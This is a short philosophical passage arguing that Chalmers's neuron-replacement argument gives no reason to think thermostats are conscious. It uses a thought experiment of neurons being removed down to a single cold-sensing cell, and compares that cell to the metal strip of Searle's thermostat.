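Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it does not support the claim that thermostats are conscious, because they lack a brain's organisation as well as its material. If the surgeons instead removed neurons without replacing them, until all that was left was one cell that responds to cold and the connection it needs to switch on a heater, the patient would lose speech, memory and judgement along the way. Their experience could therefore fade to nothing without their ever being rational, attentive and completely wrong about it. Chalmers's argument relies on the strangeness of that combination, which need not occur here, so it gives us no reason to think that the last cell feels anything.

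This last cell would also be a problem for anyone who wants to rule out thermostats because they are not alive. The cell maintains itself, is made of the same material as a brain, and signals in the same electrochemical way, but it does no more than the metal strip on Searle's wall. Someone who is sure that the cell feels nothing must have another reason, and that reason would probably apply to the metal strip too.
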